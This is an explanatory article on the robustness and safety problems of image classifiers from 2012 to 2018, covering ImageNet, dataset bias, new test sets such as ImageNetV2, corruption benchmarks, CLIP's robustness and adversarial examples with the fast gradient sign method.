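# Safety problems of supervised deep learning before language models, 2012 to 2018

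## How image classifiers were trained and tested from 2012

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of what it shows, such as a cat, a tumour or a pedestrian. Between 2012 and 2018, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) almost completely replaced other kinds of image classifier. A CNN applies the same small filters across an image, and it learns those filters from examples instead of having a programmer design them. CNNs did very well on the standard tests, and companies, hospitals and police forces soon began using them. But they also failed in ways that the tests had not revealed. They misclassified slightly changed pictures, relied on accidental cues such as the background, worked less well for some groups of people than for others, and gave wrong answers with high confidence. The way researchers trained and scored the networks explains much of why they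 could do well on tests and still fail in these ways.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that paid online workers sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed image features and had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%.

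In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a CNN in the ImageNet competition under the name SuperVision. It is now known as AlexNet, after its first author. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They got this result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger release of ImageNet. The official table from ImageNet (2012) also lists a SuperVision entry that used only the supplied data, at 16.4%. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up, so the lead did not depend on averaging or extra data.

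The field quickly switched to CNNs, which the vast majority of entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, after which the organizers retired the classification contest. People sometimes called the later networks superhuman because the usual figure for human error is about 5%. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, by AI Impacts, traces that figure to one person, the better-performing annotator in a comparison, whose error was 5.1%. The figure also partly measures how well a person knows dogs, because 120 of the contest's 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

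Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all deployed deep networks widely within a few years of the 2012 ImageNet contest. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues listed medical diagnosis among the decisions that people entrusted to neural networks, and gave the example of a self-driving car that uses one to detect pedestrians. Deep networks also came into use for recognizing faces and reading X-rays. These tasks differed greatly, but the recipe stayed close to the one from the contest.

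### From labelled pictures to a prediction

Image classifiers were trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, called a label. To collect labeled pictures, the ImageNet team searched for each category's name on several search engines, in English and in translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the object. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the ImageNet contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

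AlexNet took in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer had 96 filters, each with an 11 by 11 grid of weights for each colour. The network laid a filter's grids over one patch of the image, multiplied every weight by the pixel value beneath it and added up the products, then moved four pixels along and repeated this. A large sum meant that the patch resembled the filter's pattern. The network set negative sums to zero and passed the results to the next layer, whose filters responded to combinations of the earlier patterns. After training, many of the first filters responded to edges at a particular angle and others to blobs of colour, though nobody had designed them to. AlexNet had five such layers, followed by three that mixed information from the whole image, with 60 million weights in all.

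The last layer produces one number per category. Researchers call these numbers logits. They can take any value, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of category k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose there are only three categories, cat, dog and fox, and the logits are 3, 1 and 0. The softmax gives 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for fox. The network's prediction is the category with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 84%. (Whether a network that is 84% confident is also right 84% of the time is a separate question, the question of calibration.)

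Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

loss = −log p(correct label)

If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.17. If it shows a fox, the loss is 3.17, because the network gave "fox" a probability of only 4%. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Krizhevsky and colleagues did this in batches of 128 images and went through the training set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards.

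The loss depends only on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. Any pattern in the pixels that helps predict "cat" on the training images will therefore lower the loss, whether or not the pattern is part of a cat.

A network with 60 million weights can also fit peculiarities of individual training images, so its error on those images is a poor guide to its quality. Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set and use the validation set to make choices about the training itself. The Toronto team, for example, cut the size of the weight changes tenfold whenever the validation error stopped improving. The test set is for the final score. In the 2012 ImageNet contest it held 100,000 images, and the organizers kept the labels secret so that nobody could tune a network to them.

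### What a test score measures

A test on unseen images reveals when a network has merely memorized its training set. What else it can reveal depends on where those images come from. The ImageNet organizers collected their validation and test images in the same way as the training images, then divided them at random between the validation and test sets. The standard theory formalizes this by assuming that training, validation and test examples all come from one probability distribution, p0, over pairs of images and labels. Guo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for the methods in their paper, but many papers of the period leave it unstated.

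Write h(x) for the classifier's prediction on image x, and let 1[h(x) ≠ y] be 1 when the prediction differs from the true label y and 0 when it does not. The expected error under p0 is

Err(p0) = Σ p0(x, y) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

where the sum runs over all possible pairs of image and label. The test score is an estimate of this quantity, and a very good one. With 100,000 random test images and an error near 15%, the standard error is about a tenth of a percentage point. In practice the Toronto team found that their validation and test errors never differed by more than that.

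A hospital or a car maker needs a different number. Their images come from some other distribution p*, with other cameras, other people and other weather, and the error that matters to them is

Err(p*) = Σ p*(x, y) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

The classifier is the same in both formulas. Only the weights on its mistakes have changed, and that is enough to break the link between the two errors. Take a classifier that errs on 2% of images from group A and 40% of images from group B. The groups could be two kinds of camera, or daylight and night. Its overall error depends on the mixture:

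| Share of group B in the data | Expected error |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 40% |

If 5% of the test images belong to group B, the developers see an error of 3.9%, which may satisfy them. Where half of the images belong to group B, the same classifier has an error of about 20%. A larger test set with the same proportions would only measure the 3.9% more precisely.

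If no pair of image and label is more than k times as common under p* as under p0, then Err(p*) is at most k times Err(p0). In the example, Group B becomes ten times as common, so the error is at most 39%. But developers can use this bound only if they know how p* differs from p0, and they usually do not. If p* includes images that p0 never produces, no finite k exists and the test score gives no bound, because errors on those images add nothing to Err(p0).

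Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The shift may be mild, as when familiar objects appear in new proportions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a more extreme case, since it is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as an animal of an unknown species. A standard softmax classifier cannot output "none of these", because its probabilities over the known categories always add up to 1.

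Shift is especially damaging when a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between corner and shape, because it had learned to use the corners. At least three rules fitted the original data: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. No test on data from the same source could have shown which rule the network had learned. The network was not a CNN, and Geirhos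 and colleagues note that a CNN could not have learned this particular shortcut. CNNs could learn others, such as treating grass as a sign of cows.

In medicine the question is often yes or no, and researchers tend to report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, three sick and three healthy patients make nine pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If the sick patient gets the higher score in eight of them, the AUC is about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Like an error rate, the AUC is an average over the patients in the test set, so it can get worse when the patients change.

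### Torralba and Efros on dataset bias

Researchers had a warning about dataset bias before AlexNet. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier, not a neural network, to identify which of twelve well-known datasets a photograph came from, using 1,000 images from each. It named the right dataset 39% of the time, where chance is 8%. Differences in subject matter could have explained this result, since some datasets might be full of city streets and others of landscapes. They therefore repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier was still right 61% of the time, where chance is 20%. One dataset had a strong bias towards side views of cars, while ImageNet tended towards racing cars.

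In their second experiment, they trained a classifier on each of six datasets to find images with cars, then tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images with cars above those without. On average, classifiers scored 53.4 on test images from the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on images from the other five. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 and 34.4.

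These averages also depend on how hard each test set was. When the task was to classify people instead of cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on images from other datasets (33.9) than on ImageNet's own (20.7). Holding the test set fixed and varying the training data gives a fairer comparison. On ImageNet's test images of people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7, while those trained on other datasets averaged 13.1. In both classification tasks, and on all six test sets, the classifier trained on the same dataset as the test images beat the average of the others. Training on a different dataset therefore does lower performance, though the size of the loss depends on how it is measured.

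Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Search engines return particular kinds of picture, photographers tend to centre the object, and labellers disagree about what a word covers. They worried most about the images without the object, which few people had studied. If all the boats in a dataset are on water and the dataset has few pictures of empty water, a classifier can learn to label any picture of water "boat".

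They also considered the objection that the datasets might be fine and the algorithms of 2011 too weak to learn the right thing. They replied that no sensible algorithm could learn what a family car looks like from the side if its only examples were racing cars seen from behind. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) tried to address the problem by changing the algorithm, using a model that learns one set of weights for the peculiarities of each dataset and another set shared by all of them. Stronger networks and bigger collections have not removed the signatures. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, repeated the game with modern networks and three very large collections and reached 84.7%, where chance is 33%. A recognizable signature does not prove that an object classifier will fail elsewhere, but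 it shows that a network can pick up on differences between datasets that their makers never intended.

Ten later cases, in order of date:

- 2013: researchers find adversarial examples, images with tiny deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them.
- 2016: a research agenda makes distribution shift part of AI safety.
- 2016: researchers set out a standard test of whether a network can recognize unfamiliar inputs.
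- 2017: Guo and colleagues measure how far the confidence of modern networks has drifted from their accuracy.
- February 2018: the Gender Shades audit compares commercial face classifiers across gender and skin type.
- March 2018: an Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona.
- 2018: a pneumonia detector turns out to recognize the hospital that took the X-ray.
- 2018: experiments show how heavily CNNs rely on texture and background.
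- 2018 and 2019: researchers try well-known classifiers on new test sets and corrupted photographs.
- 2018 and 2019: nurses in Thai clinics use a network to screen patients for eye disease.

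## New test sets and corrupted photographs

By 2018 researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same few test sets for most of a decade. Developers tended to keep whatever raised the score, so some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting those test pictures. Keeping the test pictures out of training does not prevent this once developers have checked their score on them many times. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting by building new test sets, following the original procedures, and scoring published networks on them.

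### A new test set for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers picked them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Tiny Images still held plenty of suitable pictures, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues could draw a new test set from it for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

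The team building a new CIFAR-10 test set first had to match the mix of pictures within each class. The most common search word behind CIFAR-10's airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of ordinary airliners would have tested something different. To match the mix, the team traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its search word and kept the original proportions. One researcher labelled the new pictures using the instruction sheet given to CIFAR-10's student labellers, and another checked the labels, as the original researchers had done. The team removed near-copies of existing pictures and ran no classifier on the new ones until the set was complete. The set, now called CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 pictures.

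All 30 classifiers tested did worse on the new test set. VGG and ResNet networks, two widely used families of CNN, fell from about 93% accuracy to about 85%. The best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, so its error rate more than doubled.

Recht and colleagues then tried to explain the gap away:

- Chance could account for about 1.2 points in either direction.
- Some 800 of the 10,000 original test pictures were near-copies of training pictures, and classifiers almost never got those wrong. That explains at most one point.
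- Adjusting a VGG network's training settings to suit the new pictures raised its accuracy only from 85.25% to 85.84%.
- Reshuffling the original training and test pictures and retraining three networks gave scores close to the published ones, so the old test set was not an unusually easy draw from CIFAR-10.

They also added half of the new pictures to the training set and tested on the other half. Accuracy barely moved, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. The team took this as a sign that the new pictures did not differ much from the old. The evidence is weak, though, because the 1,010 added pictures made up only about 2% of the enlarged training set.

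### ImageNetV2

The same team, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, repeated the exercise on ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same years as ImageNet's own. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how obviously the picture shows the object.

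The team mixed some of ImageNet's original validation pictures into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too. For each of the 1,000 categories, they chose ten new pictures with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the originals. These 10,000 pictures are the main version of ImageNetV2. The accuracies below count only a network's first guess.

| Network | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
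| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

With five guesses allowed per image, the best network's accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one. Recht and colleagues compare this loss to about five years of progress in the ImageNet contest.

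### Overfitting or harder pictures

Let p0 be the distribution behind the old test set and p1 the one behind the new. The rise in a network's measured error splits exactly into three parts:

new error − old error = [Err(p0) − old error] + [Err(p1) − Err(p0)] + [new error − Err(p1)]

Overfitting to the old test pictures, distribution shift and chance can all contribute to the difference between a network's accuracy on the old test set and on a new one. With 10,000 pictures, chance contributes about one percentage point at most. Measurements on a single network cannot separate the effect of overfitting from that of distribution shift.

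A long series of networks can help, because the later ones came out of more years of tuning on the same test set. If tuning had mostly fitted the old pictures, later networks would keep improving on the old set and gain little on the new one. The data show the opposite pattern. AlexNet ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet and ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both, and few networks moved by much. A straight line fits the scores well:

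new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

On ImageNet, a network that scored ten points higher on the old pictures scored about eleven points higher on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, the same lead grew to about seventeen points. Progress on the old test sets therefore carried over to new pictures, at least of this kind. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting might still have lowered every network's score on the new pictures by roughly the same number of points, which would leave the ranking intact.

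They prefer the explanation that the new pictures are slightly harder, and they illustrate it with a simple model. Every picture has a difficulty, every network has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Suppose that difficulties follow a normal distribution, and that the new set is harder on average but equally varied. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − v

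where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and v is the same for every network. Setting v to one third predicts new accuracies of 73% for PNASNet, 43% for AlexNet and 24% for an older method without a neural network, which scored 35.1% on the original. The measured values were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%. A single number thus comes close to describing the drop over the whole range of classifiers. The model is only an illustration, as its makers stress, and it leaves open what makes a picture hard.

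Selection frequency is part of the answer. The team built two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same candidate pictures, using ones that more workers had selected.

| How the team chose the new pictures | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

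All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. It varies as much among nearly all the CNNs in the study that came after AlexNet.

### The reply by Engstrom and colleagues

The original validation pictures had a mean selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been no harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognizable a picture is. If eight of ten select it, the rate among all workers might be 70% or 90%. Flickr searches return many poor matches, so a Flickr picture with a high estimate is fairly likely to be a mediocre one whose estimate was high by chance. ImageNet's pictures had already been filtered, so the same estimate is less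 likely to be too high for them. Matching the estimates therefore pairs ImageNet's pictures with slightly less recognizable ones from Flickr.

A simplified version of their model shows how large the effect can be. Let n be the number of workers per picture, and let α and β be the parameters of a beta distribution that describes how recognizable the Flickr pictures are. The matched set then behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) comes from the intended distribution and the rest from unfiltered Flickr. For n = 10 and α = β = 2, about 29% of the mixture is unfiltered. Adding workers reduces the unfiltered share, but it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

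To test the idea on the real data, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The ImageNetV2 pictures were less recognizable, averaging 80.7% against 85.2% for the originals. After correcting for the bias, the team could not explain about 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

This weakens the claim that networks lose 11 points or more of accuracy on a faithful copy of their original test set, but the networks are still just as sensitive to the choice of pictures. Recht and colleagues had already attributed the drop to harder pictures, and the reply explains how those pictures got into the new set. The explanation doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, where nobody matched selection frequencies. In a small experiment, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between CIFAR-10.1 and the original test set, which suggests that the new pictures were harder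 only for the networks.

### ImageNet-C

New photographs differ from old ones in ways that are hard to name, so another approach is to damage the original photographs in known ways. The ImageNet-C benchmark does this. It first appeared in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) and took its standard form in Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019).

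A program applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital changes: altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

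Each of the 15 types of corruption comes in five strengths, which makes 75 versions of every picture. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test how a network performs on unfamiliar damage. Unlike adversarial perturbations, the corruptions are not designed to fool a particular network.

Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to combine. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's errors. If E(s) is a network's error at strength s of some corruption and A(s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

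CE = [E(1) + … + E(5)] / [A(1) + … + A(5)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all pictures. The relative version measures how much the corruption itself increases error by first subtracting each network's error on clean pictures. Suppose a modern network has an error of 24% on clean pictures and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% in fog, while AlexNet has 44% on clean pictures and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% in fog. The modern network's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, because it makes fewer errors in total. Its relative corruption error is 100%, because fog adds 130 points to each network's total (250 − 5 × 24 and 350 − 5 × 44), reducing their accuracy by the same amount.

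Between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-50 in 2015, the error on clean pictures fell by 45%, from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the mean corruption error (mCE) fell only from 100 to 76.7. ResNet-50 improved most on changes in brightness, with a corruption error of 57, and very little on frosted-glass blur, with an error of 89. In relative terms, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no gain in robustness, and their plot of the relative scores suggests a slight decline.

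The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which tests the stability of a network's predictions. In one of its sequences, a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time for about 30 frames, and the score is based on how often the predicted label changes between frames. Existing networks' predictions changed surprisingly often.

### People and networks under noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people with three well-known CNNs on twelve kinds of degraded picture, using about 83,000 laboratory trials. People were more robust to nearly all of them, and the networks' mistakes grew less like human mistakes as the pictures got worse.

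Geirhos and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training networks on damaged pictures. The networks then beat people on the exact kind of damage they had trained on, but did extremely poorly on other kinds. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. Both kinds of noise just make a picture look grainy to a person. The networks had apparently learned to undo one particular statistical pattern. This is discouraging for car makers, because nobody can list in advance every kind of damage that rain, dirt and a failing camera will cause.

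### Effective robustness

If a new network does better on ImageNetV2, it may be more robust, or it may simply be a better classifier that moved up the same line as all the others. A measure called effective robustness separates the two. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined it as

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy)

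Here β is a curve fitted to standard networks. It gives the expected accuracy on the shifted test set for a network with a given ordinary accuracy. A network on the curve has an effective robustness of zero.

Effective robustness can mislead when used alone. Suppose a network scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, exactly as the line from Recht and colleagues predicts. A training method meant to make it more robust then lowers its ImageNet score to 70% and leaves its ImageNetV2 score at 63%. The line now predicts 57.5%, so effective robustness has risen from zero to 5.5 points, although the network handles shifted pictures no better than before. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change a method makes to accuracy on the shifted test set, which is zero in this example.

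Of the 204 models they plotted, only a few had positive values on both measures, and none had large values on both. Recht and colleagues had seen a hint of this on CIFAR-10.1, where a network trained to resist deliberate perturbations landed almost exactly on the line. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), robustness to artificial changes does not necessarily carry over to natural ones either. So in 2020, the dependable way to do better on new photographs was to start with a more accurate classifier.

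### CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts instead of from photographs sorted into fixed categories. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half does the same for text. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, a user supplies the names of the possible categories, and CLIP picks the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

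Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, report 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNetV2 for a mid-sized version. The line from Recht and colleagues predicts

1.11 × 66.7 − 20.2 = 53.8%

so this version has an effective robustness of about 7 points. The networks in the table above lie within about 1.5 points of the line. CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than VGG-19 (74.2%) and still loses only about 6 points on the new pictures, where VGG-19 loses 12.

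CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so the gain could have had several causes. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its make-up, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the loss function. They found that the more varied make-up of the training data was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing. This fits the older results on dataset bias, since the peculiarities of a single collection matter less when the training data is broader.

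In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) give more weight to architecture. They replaced CLIP's transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with a different design called Mamba, and trained the model on 12 million image-text pairs. On one ImageNet variant, their model beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. On ImageNetV2, one version reached 37.0%, against 34.4% for the best transformer trained on the same pairs. These are raw accuracies, so the model could be a better classifier in general without being more robust, and the team was promoting its own design. They also raise a fair doubt about whether CLIP would look as robust on tests built to expose spurious correlations as it does on variants of ImageNet.

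### Measurements from 2026

CLIP does well on new photographs but much worse on corrupted ones. The version that Huang and colleagues tested averages 25.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C, 41 points below its score on clean pictures. They also tried more than 20 methods that adapt CLIP to incoming pictures during use, without labels. On corrupted pictures, the best method reached 30.9%, and two others fell below 5%.

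Milder damage does much less harm. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels. They applied nine common edits at strengths meant to reflect everyday editing, including JPEG compression, blur and changes in contrast. They concluded that the models are generally non-robust.

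That conclusion applies to the embeddings. For each picture, the team measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all its edited versions. A radius of 0 means the edits leave the embeddings unchanged, and 1 means they scatter the embeddings evenly in all directions. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. Under defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller average radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2.

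For most users, the effect on accuracy matters more:

| Edit | CLIP, zero-shot (68.4% on clean pictures) | DINOv2 with a trained classifier (86.6% on clean pictures) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 |

These are average losses in percentage points on ImageNet. A loss of eight or nine points to blur could matter a good deal in a clinic or a car, though "non-robust" seems a harsh word for a model that loses two points to JPEG compression. Liu and colleagues brought the embeddings of original and JPEG-compressed pictures closer together by training further on 20,000 images, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Noise training failed to transfer in 2018, which is a reason to test such a fix on each new kind of damage before relying on it.

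Artificial corruptions can also help researchers choose which pictures to test physically. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, studied 44 classifiers on pictures that a camera had photographed again from a screen or a print. Because such tests are slow and expensive, the researchers looked for a way to rank pictures by risk. For every picture that a classifier got right when clean, they averaged the probability it gave to the correct label across 18 artificial corruptions, and ranked the pictures from the lowest average (riskiest) to the highest. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. When they ranked the pictures by the classifier's confidence on the clean version instead, the riskiest fifth contained 58% and 36%. A random fifth would contain about 20%.

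## Adversarial examples

An attacker tailors the changes in an adversarial example to a particular network. The changes can therefore be far weaker than fog or camera noise, which damage a picture in the same way whichever network classifies it. They are often too weak for a person to notice.

### The 2013 finding

A tiny change to a photograph of a bus does not turn the bus into something else, so a good classifier ought to keep its answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that classifiers often do not. They searched for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give the picture x a chosen wrong label l:

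minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Ordinary training adjusts the weights, but this search leaves them fixed and adjusts the pixels until the network gives the wrong label.

The search succeeded on every picture and every network tested. In one set of examples, AlexNet classified each altered photograph as an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise was much less harmful. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial changes made the digits hard to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

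The altered pictures also fooled networks that were not used to make them. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into halves and trained small networks on each. They then made adversarial examples for one network and tested them on two others, which normally had an error of about 2%.

| Second network | Error on the original examples | Error with the changes enlarged | Error with random noise of the enlarged size |
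| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different design, same training images | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same design, other half of the images | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

Few adversarial examples made with the smallest possible changes also fooled a network trained on different images, but almost half did when the changes were slightly larger. These networks were not CNNs, but later researchers found the same effect, now called transferability, in many kinds of model. It matters for security because an attacker without access to a target network can train their own, make adversarial examples for it and try them on the target.

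Researchers soon extended the attacks from image files to the physical world. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that transferability had by then enabled attacks on real-world systems for classifying images and detecting objects.

### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that the examples might lie in tiny pockets that random testing almost never hits, but that exist close to nearly every picture. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Multiplied together, the limits for the eight layers allow a change to grow almost 800,000-fold. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

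A simpler explanation came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change every input by at most ε. The best strategy is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

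change in score = ε × (|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. AlexNet's input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the average absolute weight is 0.01, the score changes by

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

Suppose a classifier's logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. If changing each pixel value by at most one step adds 5.9 to the logit for fox, the probability of fox rises from 4% to 94%.

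The same formula explains why random noise has little effect on the score. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel out. When every weight is 0.01 in size, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. This suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

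x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

The attacker uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value, rather than on the weights as in training, and then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at 0.1, this single step made a CNN misclassify 87% of its CIFAR-10 test images, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. With ε at 0.25, the error of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the problem does not require a deep network. These changes were much larger than 1/255, although people could still read the digits.

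The success of a one-step attack is good evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to make networks vulnerable, but it does not rule out other causes.

### Adversarial training

An obvious defence is to make adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, one network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested it with the same kind of attack they had used in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when the allowed changes are large, a network trained on one-step examples can learn to classify them correctly but have no resistance to a stronger attack.

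They therefore started from a precise statement of what a robust network should achieve:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8. The inner maximum is the loss after the worst change in S, and training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of this loss over pictures x and labels y. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only δ = 0.

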